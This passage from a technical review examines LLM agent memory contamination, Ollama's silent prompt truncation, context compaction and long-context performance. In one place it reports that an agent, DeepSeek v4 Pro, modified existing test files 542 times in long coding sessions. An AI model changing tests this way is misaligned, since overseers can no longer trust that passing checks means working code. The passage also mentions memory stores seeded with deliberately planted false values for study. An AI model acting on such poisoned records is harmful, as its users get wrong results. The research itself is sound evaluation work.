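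These results are good evidence against storing the rules, but weaker evidence that errors cause more errors. Wang and colleagues found that suspect rules tended to follow earlier suspect rules. But they labelled a rule suspect based on how well agents did after using it, so a group of hard tasks could produce both poor results and similar rules without one rule causing the next. Their remedy also doesn't fully prevent past errors from affecting later runs, because a run shaped by bad guidance stays in the store.

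### Stores that clean themselves

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), some agent memory stores that started with errors became almost clean without outside help, so the agents cannot have copied every error they read. Each store covers a single invented fact, such as a company's revenue, and starts with ten records, some of which give a false figure. At each step the model reads eight records chosen at random, answers a question about the fact, and adds its answer to the store. Nothing is deleted, so the store holds 160 records after 150 steps.

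Chen and colleagues ran this experiment 220 times with five small and medium-sized models, starting with nine false records out of ten. In 173 runs, more than half of the final records were false, often nearly all of them. In 39 runs, the share of false records fell to about 30% or less. Only 8 runs ended in between, so almost no run ended near the overall average.

Two runs of Gemma-3-27B show how the outcomes separate. In both, seven of the eight records in the first step were false. One run added a true answer and the other a false one:

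| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| False share after the first answer | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| False share after 21 answers | 32.3% | 96.8% |
| False share at the end | 6.9% | 99.4% |
| True answers out of 150 | 148 | 0 |

The runs used different invented facts, and the choice of fact generally made a large difference to the results, so chance may not be the only reason the runs diverged.

The average direction follows from a simple calculation. Let $f$ be the false share of the store, $g(f)$ the probability that the model adds a false record at that share, and $n$ the number of records. The expected change in one step is roughly

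$$\Delta f \approx \frac{g(f) - f}{n}.$$

The share of false records in an agent's memory falls on average if new records are false less often than stored ones. For example, it falls if 30% of stored records are false and 20% of new ones are. EHRAgent, by contrast, began with correct records but failed more than 80% of its tasks, so storing every run was bound to fill its memory with failures.

The formula doesn't predict how a single run will end. Four of the five models initially added false records less often than 90% of the time, yet most of their stores ended up mostly false. Chen and colleagues have no full explanation for this, but they identify several conditions that change the odds:

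- **Early corrections.** With 15 true records added from outside, 20% of the stores ended up mostly false if the records came first, 33% if they were spread out and 40% if they came last. With none, the figure was 47%. These rates come from only 15 runs each, but the order held in a test with 220 runs per schedule. One true record cuts a false share of 90% to 82% in a store of 10, but only to 89.4% in a store of 160.
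- **The model's own knowledge.** In a version with real capital cities, the model repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the facts it knew least well and 41% for those it knew best, even when all eight records were false.
- **How the software retrieves records.** When it picked the records most similar to the question, stores stayed close to where they started. Only 3% of those that began with one false record in ten ended up mostly false, compared with 53% under random retrieval. All those that began with nine false records did. Similarity search returned the same eight records at every step, so new answers had little influence.

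Storing only answers that agree with the majority can preserve errors. This check helped or made no difference in stores that started mostly correct, but in stores that started mostly false, it rejected the corrections and left about 99% of the records false. It tests only for agreement, unlike the strict rule in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, which compared each run with the right answer.

Asking the same question several times could reveal a contaminated store while it can still be saved. When 90% of the records were false, four models gave the right answer 13% to 23% of the time on a single try. With eight random retrievals, at least one answer was right for 63% to 75% of the questions. Disagreement among the answers doesn't show which one is true, but the operator can use it to decide where to look for false records. This would be less useful with similarity search, which keeps returning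 the same records.

### Checking records before acting

StateWise is also the name of the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose. Before an agent takes an action that changes something, the software works through these steps:

1. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the model plan again, to find the records that affect the action.
2. It checks those records against the current state of the project, or asks the developer about matters that only a person can decide.
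3. It corrects any wrong record in the store and keeps the old version for reference.
4. The model makes a new plan, which must pass a separate safety check.

When the record was corrupted, this raised correct outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3% and eliminated unsafe actions. The plain agent achieved 80.7% with a correct record, so some of the gain must come from the extra checks and answers rather than from repairing the error. The developer was simulated, and each task had only one faulty record.

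On a second set of 150 tasks, StateWise produced correct outcomes in 88.7% of cases, and simpler safeguards did worse. Asking a person to approve each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct. When the agent was told to look up current information, only 42.0% were correct, partly because it did so in just 105 of the tasks.

Correcting the store also helped with later work. In 32 sequences of four tasks, agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks after a repair and 1.0% with the corrupted record still in place. The method from *Ask or Assume?*, in which a coding agent asks when it is uncertain, reached 6.2%. An agent that trusts an outdated record has little reason to be uncertain.

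Checking an agent's memory for errors requires evidence from outside that memory. MemDoctor has the model check its answer against the stored records and their earlier versions. On one benchmark, this raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%, correcting 94 wrong answers but making 44 right ones wrong. In two thirds of the cases with an injected wrong value, the model found no error because its answer agreed with the record.

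### Tracing an error and redoing the work

Deleting a faulty record that an agent has already used leaves in place the conclusions and later records that relied on it. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent's software logs what each step relied on. The method uses this log to trace what depended on the faulty record, keeps any result that has independent support, and redoes only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

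They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. In 42 of these the main fault was a deliberately planted or corrupted value. The others involved outdated records, records from the wrong user, and errors introduced when a model merged several records. After each successful repair, they ran the last request again with the repaired store to see whether the failure came back. The fourth column below combines the two results:

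| Repair | Fixed at first (%) | Of those, failed again (%) | Fixed and stayed fixed (%) | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all retrieved records | 34.0 | 43.1 | 19 | 4.1 |
| Trace the error and redo the affected steps | 85.3 | 26.6 | 63 | 5.7 |
| Let a model decide what to redo | 77.3 | 12.1 | 68 | 9.8 |
| Delete the faulty records and redo nearly every step | 84.0 | 7.1 | 78 | 24.0 |

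Tracing fixed the most answers at first, but letting a model decide left more answers fixed on the second run. Redoing nearly everything produced the most durable repairs but took about four times as many model calls as tracing. The extra calls may be worthwhile for outdated records, where 78.1% of the repairs made by tracing failed again.

The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up records derived from a faulty one, because nearly all of the derived records had independent support and the method never removed any. The experiment also started from a list of the faulty records, whereas an operator would first have to find them.

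## Local model servers that cut long prompts without warning

When a prompt is too long for the context window, the software that runs the model may truncate it without returning an error. This does harm because the model never reads the text that was cut.

Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own computer. Other software sends it prompts and receives replies, as with a commercial API. An insurance company might use it to keep customers' messages on its own network. Ollama has a setting for the size of the context window, and the default can be far smaller than the model supports.

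### How the default window grew

An older copy of Ollama's *FAQ* gives a default of 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English. Version 0.6.7 doubled this to 4,096 in 2025, according to tidely, in *ollama*, a note on a matching change to the code editor Zed. The release notes reproduced in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* show that version 0.15.5 then tied the default to the memory of the graphics card:

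| Graphics memory | Default window in tokens |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4,096 |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32,768 |
| 48 GiB or more | 262,144 |

Ollama's current official page, *Context length*, gives the same rule. It also recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools, about 16 times the default on a smaller card. Ollama's current FAQ still lists 4,096 as the default for everyone, probably left over from before the change.

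Under this rule, the same pipeline can behave differently on two machines. A developer with a 48 GiB card may test prompts of 20,000 tokens without trouble, then install the software on an office computer with a 16 GiB card, where four fifths of each prompt no longer fits.

### Which part the server drops

In 2025, a user of mall, a package for analyzing text with language models, found this line in Ollama's log, quoted by giocomai, in *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*: a prompt of 8,923 tokens, a limit of 2,048, and a "keep" value of 5. The code of Ollama 0.5.13, which still had the smaller default, shows what these numbers mean. If a prompt has $n$ tokens, the window holds $W$ and the keep value is $k$, the server keeps the first $k$ tokens and the last $W - k$, and drops the $n - W$ in between:

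| Position in the prompt | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | Kept |
| 6 to 6,880 | 6,875 | Dropped |
| 6,881 to 8,923 | 2,043 | Kept |

The model therefore lost 77% of its input, including everything at the beginning except perhaps a few words. The server wrote a warning to its log, but the program that sent the prompt received an ordinary reply.

The model loses more of the prompt once it starts its reply, because the reply and the prompt share the window. The shortened prompt already fills all 2,048 tokens of the window, so the server makes room by deleting the older half, again keeping the first five tokens. This removes about 1,000 more tokens, so the model writes nearly all of its reply with direct access to only about 12% of the original prompt.

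Accounts of what Ollama keeps differ because chat requests go through an earlier step with a different rule. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an online course, says that in this step the software drops the oldest messages and preserves system messages "where it can". System messages hold the developer's instructions and usually come at the start. According to a comment in Ollama's chat code for version 0.5.13, the software always includes system messages and the latest message.

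The code can drop the system message. It works backwards from the latest message, adding older ones as long as the total fits. At each older message, it also collects the system messages that come before it. If the request has only a system message and one user message, the only older message is the system message itself. Nothing comes before it, so the collection is empty. If the two messages together are too long, the code sends only the user message.

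Suppose the ticket router puts its 600-token task description in the system message, and five past tickets (750 tokens) and a new ticket (850 tokens) in the user message. The total of 2,200 tokens is only 152 over the limit, but the earlier step removes the whole description and records the loss only in the debug log, which is off by default. The remaining 1,600 tokens fit, so the later step cuts nothing and logs no warning.

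In longer conversations, this step keeps the system message. But if the system message and the latest user message are still too long combined, the later step starts cutting at the sixth token, so it removes the start of the system message first.

### Instructions lost, replies that look normal

Many prompts begin with the instruction, so truncation often removes it first. *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a report from October 2025, describes this happening to a user of RAGFlow, a program that retrieves documents and adds them to the prompt. The prompt had 4,339 tokens and the window held 4,096, so Ollama dropped 243 tokens, starting at the fifth. The cut was less than 6% of the prompt, but the user reported that it removed the instruction and that the model then made things up.

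If the instruction is at the end of the prompt, the server keeps it and cuts text from the documents instead. A pipeline that lists its best match first loses that match before the weaker ones. In one of giocomai's tests, the prompt was a long text followed by a question about the text's first ten words. The model received the question but not the beginning of the text, and it answered wrongly. With a window of 32,000 tokens, it answered correctly.

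Nothing in the shortened prompt shows where text was removed. The first few tokens run straight into the middle of a later sentence. The end of the prompt still contains the markers that trigger a chat model's reply, so the model writes a fluent answer to whatever is left. When giocomai asked mall to extract keywords about electricity from a long article, the reply was a summary. A summary is a reasonable response to part of an article with no visible request, and a reader who hadn't asked for keywords would find nothing wrong with it.

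Tests with short prompts can miss the fault, as in a case reported by mark-andrews (2025) in *Long prompts and/or system prompts being clipped or ignored when using chat_ollama*. Llama 3.3 on Ollama did about as well as GPT-4o with instructions of about 200 words and a text of 20. The next task was to mark an essay, with about 1,500 words of instructions and 2,000 words of text. GPT-4o marked it well, but Llama did not follow the instructions and wrote mainly about the reference list at the end of the essay.

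These reports show how the failure happens, but none of them measures accuracy over a whole set of inputs. The average effect depends on how many inputs are too long. If $q$ is their share, $A_0$ the accuracy on these inputs when nothing is cut and $A_t$ their accuracy after the cut, then

$$\text{drop} = q\,(A_0 - A_t).$$

Suppose 5% of tickets are too long for the context window and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 30%. Overall accuracy then falls by only 3 points, about one standard error in a test on 100 tickets. A team should therefore report accuracy on long inputs separately.

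### Settings that never arrive

All three users who tried to raise the limit through their application or an environment variable found that the new value had no effect. One had set RAGFlow to 8,192 tokens, but Ollama ran with 4,096. Another, mark-andrews, set a larger window in the request, which changed nothing, and a maintainer of the package attributed this to a bug in Ollama. In *How to increase Ollama context length*, Curiositry (2026) reports that the environment variable the documentation recommends had no effect, but that saving a copy of the model with a larger window worked. The model, which reads text from images, had returned empty output at 4,096 tokens and returned text with some errors at 10,240.

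So it is safer to check the context window that the server actually uses. The command "ollama ps" lists it for each loaded model. According to Ollama's API reference, *api* (2025), each reply also includes prompt_eval_count, the number of prompt tokens the model processed. In giocomai's test, this count was exactly 2,048.

A count equal to the limit is a clear sign of a cut, but a lower count doesn't rule one out. In the ticket example, where the whole task description disappears, the count would be about 1,600. The pipeline therefore has to compare the server's count with its own count of the full prompt.

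By December 2025, Ollama let developers set "truncate" in a request to shorten the history, and "shift" to choose whether the server discards old text or returns an error when the window fills up. The reference doesn't state what happens if a developer leaves "truncate" out. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), version 0.40.16 stopped cutting prompts silently by default in November 2026 on the interface modelled on OpenAI's Responses API. The note doesn't mention Ollama's own chat and generate interfaces, so anyone who uses those should turn truncation off explicitly and send an over-long prompt to check whether it fails.

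### Why defaults are small

A longer window takes more memory. For every token in the context, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. This store is called the KV cache. Its size per token is

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

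A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2-byte numbers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB per token. The total grows in proportion to the window:

| Window in tokens | 2-byte numbers | 1-byte numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.25 GiB | 0.13 GiB |
| 4,096 | 0.5 GiB | 0.25 GiB |
| 32,768 | 4 GiB | 2 GiB |
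| 64,000 | 7.8 GiB | 3.9 GiB |
| 131,072 | 16 GiB | 8 GiB |

The model's weights take under 5 GB in a common compressed form, so an 8 GB graphics card easily has room for the model with 4,096 tokens of context, but not with 64,000. If the weights and context together exceed the card's memory, Ollama moves part of the work to the slower main processor. A small default context lets the program start quickly on most machines, but it also means that long prompts are cut.

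The cache grows in proportion to the number of parallel requests, so four requests with 4,096 tokens each need 2 GiB, compared with 0.5 GiB for one. Storing each cached number in one byte instead of two halves the memory, usually with no noticeable effect on quality, according to Ollama's documentation. Using half a byte halves the memory again, but the loss of precision may be noticeable in long contexts.

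### Refusing, trimming or splitting

A server can reject a prompt that is too long instead of cutting it. The server of llama.cpp, an open-source program whose code Ollama uses to run many models, does this. When streaming replies, it used to return a success status and put the error message in the body, where a program that checks only the status would miss it. The change described in *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* made it return an error status instead.

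Apple's built-in language model has the same 4,096-token limit as Ollama on a GPU with little memory, but it returns an error when a prompt is too long. In *InferenceError referencing context length in FoundationModels framework*, a developer reports asking it to add paragraph breaks to a 29,000-character transcript. The request failed with an error message that included the limit, so the developer knew at once what to investigate, whereas mark-andrews first had to work out that anything was missing.

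Refusing overlong prompts suits tasks where any part of the input may matter, provided the pipeline handles the refused prompts another way, such as passing them to a person. Otherwise the customers who write the longest messages get no answer.

Another policy is to protect the instructions and shorten only the supporting material. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic version. The software breaks the documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits. It never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if the prompt still doesn't fit. This is much better than cutting by position, but if the ranking is wrong, the model may lack the one passage it needs, and its answer will look as complete as any other. Logging the dropped chunks would at least let someone trace such an error.

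A pipeline can also do this itself with a token budget. Let $W$ be the window, $I$ the task description, $E$ the examples and $R$ the space reserved for the reply. The most that a document can take up is

$$D = W - I - E - R.$$

If the window is 4,096 tokens and the description takes 600, past tickets 750 and the reply 100, a new ticket can have up to 2,646 tokens, or about 10,000 characters. If a ticket is longer, the router could first drop some past tickets, then shorten the new one from its oldest part, since the customer's latest message usually shows what they want now. The budget should also leave a margin, because four characters per token is only an average. If a model's effective context window is shorter than its nominal one, $W$ should be the effective length.

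If the pipeline must keep all of the text, it can split the text and combine the results. This works well for adding paragraph breaks to a transcript, because each part can be processed separately. The input and output must both fit in the context window, and they are about the same length. In a 4,096-token window, an instruction of 96 tokens leaves 4,000, which allows 2,000 for each part and 2,000 for its output. The transcript has about 7,250 tokens, so it would take four calls.

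Splitting often needs some overlap, so that a sentence or an exchange cut at a boundary appears whole in at least one part. A text of $L$ tokens, in parts of at most $D$ tokens that overlap by $o$, needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{L - o}{D - o} \right\rceil$$

parts, rounded up. A ticket with a year of correspondence, about 10,150 tokens, would need five with an overlap of 200. Since each call repeats the description and the examples, the model reads about 17,700 tokens in total, compared with 11,500 in a single call with a large enough window.

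The best way to combine the results depends on the question. A majority vote over the five parts would route this ticket poorly, because most of the correspondence may concern matters settled months ago. It would be better to have the model extract the open requests from each part and then choose a team in a final call. If the question is whether the customer mentions an injury anywhere, a "yes" from any part is enough, but false alarms add up. If each part has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five parts is $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10%.

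Splitting fails when the answer depends on facts in different parts, such as a promise in March and a refusal in October that contradicts it. A final call can connect them only if the earlier calls extracted both, and the call that processes the March letters may omit the promise because its prompt doesn't include the refusal. A larger window justifies the extra memory in such cases. Agents have the same problem with their growing history, which many shorten by compaction.

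## Agents that summarise their history to fit the window

Every file an agent reads and every command it runs adds text to its history, which the software resends to the model at each step, so a long job can outgrow any context window. Some local servers cut the oldest text without warning, which could remove the task description. Most agent programs instead use compaction, in which a model summarises the older history and the agent continues from the summary.

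### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex do this, and *CompactionRL* (2026) uses much the same procedure to train agents:

1. The software counts the tokens in the history and acts when the remaining space falls below a threshold.
2. It adds an instruction to summarise whatever the agent needs to finish the job.
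3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software replaces the old history with the summary, often followed by the most recent turns in full.
5. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, the model summarises the earlier summary together with everything since, as *RECAP* (2026) also describes.

Each summary builds on the previous one, so a fact missing from the first is usually missing from all later ones. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

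Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It reads the file, edits one line and runs the tests, and the long test output pushes the history over the threshold for summarising. If the summary includes the edit but not the failed tests, the agent may never finish the repair.

Some programs first try measures that use less compute than summarising. Claude Code, for example, shortens large tool outputs before it requests a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually compact their history well before the window is full, because models tend to perform worse as their input grows.

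### Up to 40 tasks in one session

Benchmarks normally start a fresh session for every task, but people often give an agent one task after another in the same session. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, measured what difference this makes on two benchmarks:

- In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. It had 160 search tasks and 95 tasks that require actions, in 20 sessions of 4 to 20 tasks.
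- In SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark from the study of short requests, it had 420 tasks in 11 sessions, one per software project, with up to 40 tasks each.

Each task also ran in a fresh session, so every comparison uses the same tasks. In the long coding sessions, the software reset the project's files before each task, but the agent kept its conversation and its home directory. In GAIA2, everything carried over, including any damage the agent had done to the calendar or contacts.

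Froger and colleagues ran everything $K$ times, with $K = 5$ for GAIA2 and $K = 3$ for coding. They report avg@K, the average success rate over all runs, and pass^K, the share of tasks solved in every run. The pass^K metric is like reliable capability, but uses repeated runs instead of different versions of the input. If an agent always solves the same half of the tasks, avg@K and pass^K are both 50%. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task in each run, avg@3 is still 50%, but pass^3 is about 12.5%.

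With a context window of 200,000 tokens, the results in percent were:

| Tasks | Model | avg@K, fresh | avg@K, long session | pass^K, fresh | pass^K, long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Search | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| Search | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.5 |
| Actions | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| Actions | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
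| Actions | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 30.5 |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 44.5 | 36.9 |
| Coding | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 30.5 |

DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average, though its loss on the action tasks alone could be due to chance. The average success of the other two models did not change significantly on any set of tasks, but their reliability fell more than their average success. GPT-5.4 solved almost as many coding tasks per run as before, but the share it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. The share solved in all three runs fell in eight of the nine comparisons, though the paper gives no error margins for this measure.

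No history on GAIA2 grew long enough for the software to summarise it, so the losses there can't be due to a full window. The software did shorten old tool outputs, 11 to 48 times per task in long sessions but fewer than four times in fresh ones.

### The script that stops at 130 contacts

All three models did less work per task in long sessions, writing 20% to 60% fewer output tokens. On GAIA2, the drop began with the second task. In the coding sessions, the models inspected about a quarter to a third fewer files, presumably because they had already worked on the project. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost little or no accuracy as a result, but DeepSeek v4 Pro made large edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

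On GAIA2, the agents also wrote small programs and saved them in the home directory for later tasks. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. If the phone holds more than 130 contacts, the program returns an incomplete list without an error, and every later task that uses it misses the same contacts. The program resembles a faulty record in an agent's memory, but summarising the conversation doesn't remove it because it is a file.

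A safer script keeps fetching until it has as many contacts as the app reports. In 1,574 runs with scripts of this general kind, agents succeeded 86.7% of the time when the script checked that it had everything and 77.2% when it used a fixed limit. The comparison pools different models and tasks, so part of the gap may come from weaker models writing more of the fixed-limit scripts.

### Smaller and larger windows

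Froger and colleagues then changed the size of the window. On GAIA2 they cut it to 32,000 tokens, which forced the software to summarise even within some single tasks. Average success in fresh sessions fell for every model:

| Model | Search, 200,000 | Search, 32,000 | Actions, 200,000 | Actions, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 70.9 | 67.6 |
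| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 58.4 |

Each result is uncertain by itself, but all six are losses, ranging from 2 to 12 points. In long sessions, the smaller window had mixed effects, from a loss of 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 on search to a gain of 2.2 points for Opus 4.6.

For the coding tasks they enlarged the window to 1 million tokens. This also made results worse. The table shows the difference in average success between long and fresh sessions, in points:

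| Model | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −6.1 | −15.1 |

With the larger window, the agent kept nearly all of its history, which grew to about 900,000 tokens. With the smaller window, the software summarised GPT-5.4's history a median of seven times per project. Summarising therefore did less harm than keeping everything. It still removed some useful knowledge, since DeepSeek v4 Pro's output rose from 29% of its fresh-session level just before a summary to 46% just after. The success rate did not clearly change after a summary.

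Froger and colleagues conclude that changing the size of the context window only trades one problem for another, but they shrank it on one benchmark and enlarged it on the other. The best size for either kind of work therefore remains unknown.

### When a shorter history makes things worse

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that agents failed sooner when the software limited their context, which seems to contradict the result with 1 million tokens. The nine models were mostly small or old, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. In the main comparison, they carried out between 2 and 32 operations, each of which could affect the final answer. In one task, the model updates several account balances and then reports one of them.

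The models received the same operations in three ways:

| Version | What the model receives | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | One operation per turn, with all earlier turns | −0.44 |
| Shortened history | One operation per turn, with a record of the current state and only recent turns | −0.69 |
| Single prompt | All operations at once | −0.40 |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success each time the number of steps doubles. Going from 2 steps to 32 takes four doublings, so the odds are multiplied by

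$$e^{4 \times (-0.44)} \approx 0.17 \qquad \text{or} \qquad e^{4 \times (-0.69)} \approx 0.06.$$

From two steps to 32, the odds of success fall to 17% of their starting value with the full history and to 6% with the shortened one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with two steps (odds of 9 to 1) would succeed about 61% of the time with 32 steps and the full history, and about 36% of the time with the shortened one.

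The slope for the single-prompt version doesn't differ significantly from the slope for the full history, which suggests that spreading the operations over many turns doesn't cause the decline. Mittal calls the single-prompt version "padded", but it contains no filler text, so it doesn't test whether long irrelevant text would cause the decline.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters and the length of the context does not. That is plausible for these tasks, but 32 short operations probably take up at most a few thousand tokens. The paper's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are less reliable. They supposedly follow from a formula in which success after $H$ steps is $r^H$, with $r = 0.61$ per step. For 8 steps, the formula gives 2%, but the paper reports 42%.

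The two studies probably don't conflict, because they shortened different kinds of history:

| Experiment | History affected | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal | Earlier steps of the same short task | Shortened | Steeper decline |
| Froger and colleagues, GAIA2 | Earlier steps of the same task | Window cut to 32,000 tokens | 2 to 12 points lower |
| Froger and colleagues, coding | Mostly finished tasks, up to 900,000 tokens | Kept instead of summarised | 4 to 9 points lower |

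An agent that keeps accounts needs every earlier balance change, and one mistake in the record it carries forward makes the answer wrong. A coding agent on its thirtieth task seldom needs details from its second task. This explanation is likely but untested, because neither study varied the length and the need for old information separately on the same models.

### What gets lost in a summary

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests compaction in the middle of a task. The researchers chose 200 web search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and had one of twelve models summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary, with no more steps than the original run had needed.

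On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5, finishing 68.5%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because a task solved three times can fail on the fourth try, and the limit left no room for extra steps. The summaries were also very short. For coding tasks stopped at the 25% mark, the history averaged 2,300 tokens, which left about 230 for the summary. An agent that compacts near the limit of a 200,000-token window has room for a much longer summary.

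The point at which compaction happened had opposite effects on search and coding:

| Tasks finished (%) | After 25% of the steps | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding, with no summary at all | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a summary made later has more to preserve. A coding agent's edits remain in the project's files, so even without a summary it finished 71.9% of the tasks when it continued from the files left at the 75% mark. It finished only 15.6% when it started from the original files with the same few steps left.

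When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a guess as fact, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) addresses the second problem by removing every entry that doesn't come from a tool's output or from earlier memory.

### Why length hurts when everything fits

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) show in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a long input can hurt a model's performance even when the model overlooks nothing in it. They split short problems into the facts and the question, and put filler text in between. They also asked the model to repeat both word for word, to check that it could still find them.

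With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower. In another example, with 25,000 spaces as filler, the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. The model worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

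In the strictest test, Du and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. The facts and the question were as visible as in a short prompt, only further apart. Llama's accuracy still fell:

| Task | No filler (%) | 3,750 hidden tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
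| Exam questions | 62.8 | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |

Distraction can't be the cause here. Du and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because models seldom see related pieces of text so far apart in training. But distance is not the only factor. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B when the facts came right before the question and the spaces came before both.

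Larger models did better. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini improved on school mathematics. A Claude model lost up to 68 points on the exam questions, but the paper lists identical figures for it on two other tasks, so its results may contain an error. All these models are now old.

These results explain why the effective context window is often shorter than the advertised one. Tirmazi and colleagues define it as the point beyond which a model's reasoning gets unacceptably worse. To measure it, a team has to decide how large a loss it will accept. If $A(\ell)$ is the accuracy at input length $\ell$, $\ell_0$ is a short input, $\delta$ is the acceptable loss and $W$ is the advertised window, then

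$$W_{\text{eff}} = \max\{L \le W : A(\ell) \ge A(\ell_0) - \delta \ \text{ for all } \ell_0 \le \ell \le L\}.$$

A model's effective window depends on the task. If a loss of 5 points is acceptable, Llama's effective window is between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens for school mathematics and below 3,750 for the other three tasks in the table, compared with an advertised window of 128,000.

Newer studies support this. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) looked up facts that each had a unique identifier and found no drop in performance in the middle of the input, even when the input filled 97.5% of Claude's window. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did well with 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the tasks became harder.

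Agents can fail far below the advertised limit too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random text after the description of simple, harmless tasks. With 200,000 tokens of random text, the score fell from 80% to 40% for GPT-4.1-nano, which has a 1-million-token window, and to zero for Grok 4 Fast, which has a 2-million-token window. Random text is an extreme case, but in *LOCA-bench* (2026), where the context grows as the agent works, a gap between stronger and weaker models appeared at around 32,000 tokens and kept widening.

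If length itself does harm, moving the relevant facts into a short prompt should help. Du and colleagues had the model recite the facts it needed, then solve the problem from the recited text alone. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long documents. The method only works if the model finds the right facts. It has an advantage over compaction because the model has the question when it chooses what to keep.

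### Dropping old tool outputs

In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. They compared two ways of shortening the agent's history on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a short note and kept the agent's own reasoning and actions. Summarising condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten in full.

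In each cell, the figures are for the full history, masking and summarising, in that order:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 / 15.0 / 16.0 | 1.12 / 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 / 24.6 / 24.8 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 1.29 / 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 / 35.6 / 36.0 | 0.41 / 0.18 / 0.24 |
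| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 / 36.4 / 31.4 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by half or more in four of the five cases and did about as well as summarising. The solve rate fell significantly only in the last row, by 4 points with masking and 9 with summarising. Masking needs no extra model call, but it only slows the growth of the history, so a very long session still needs summaries or some other limit.

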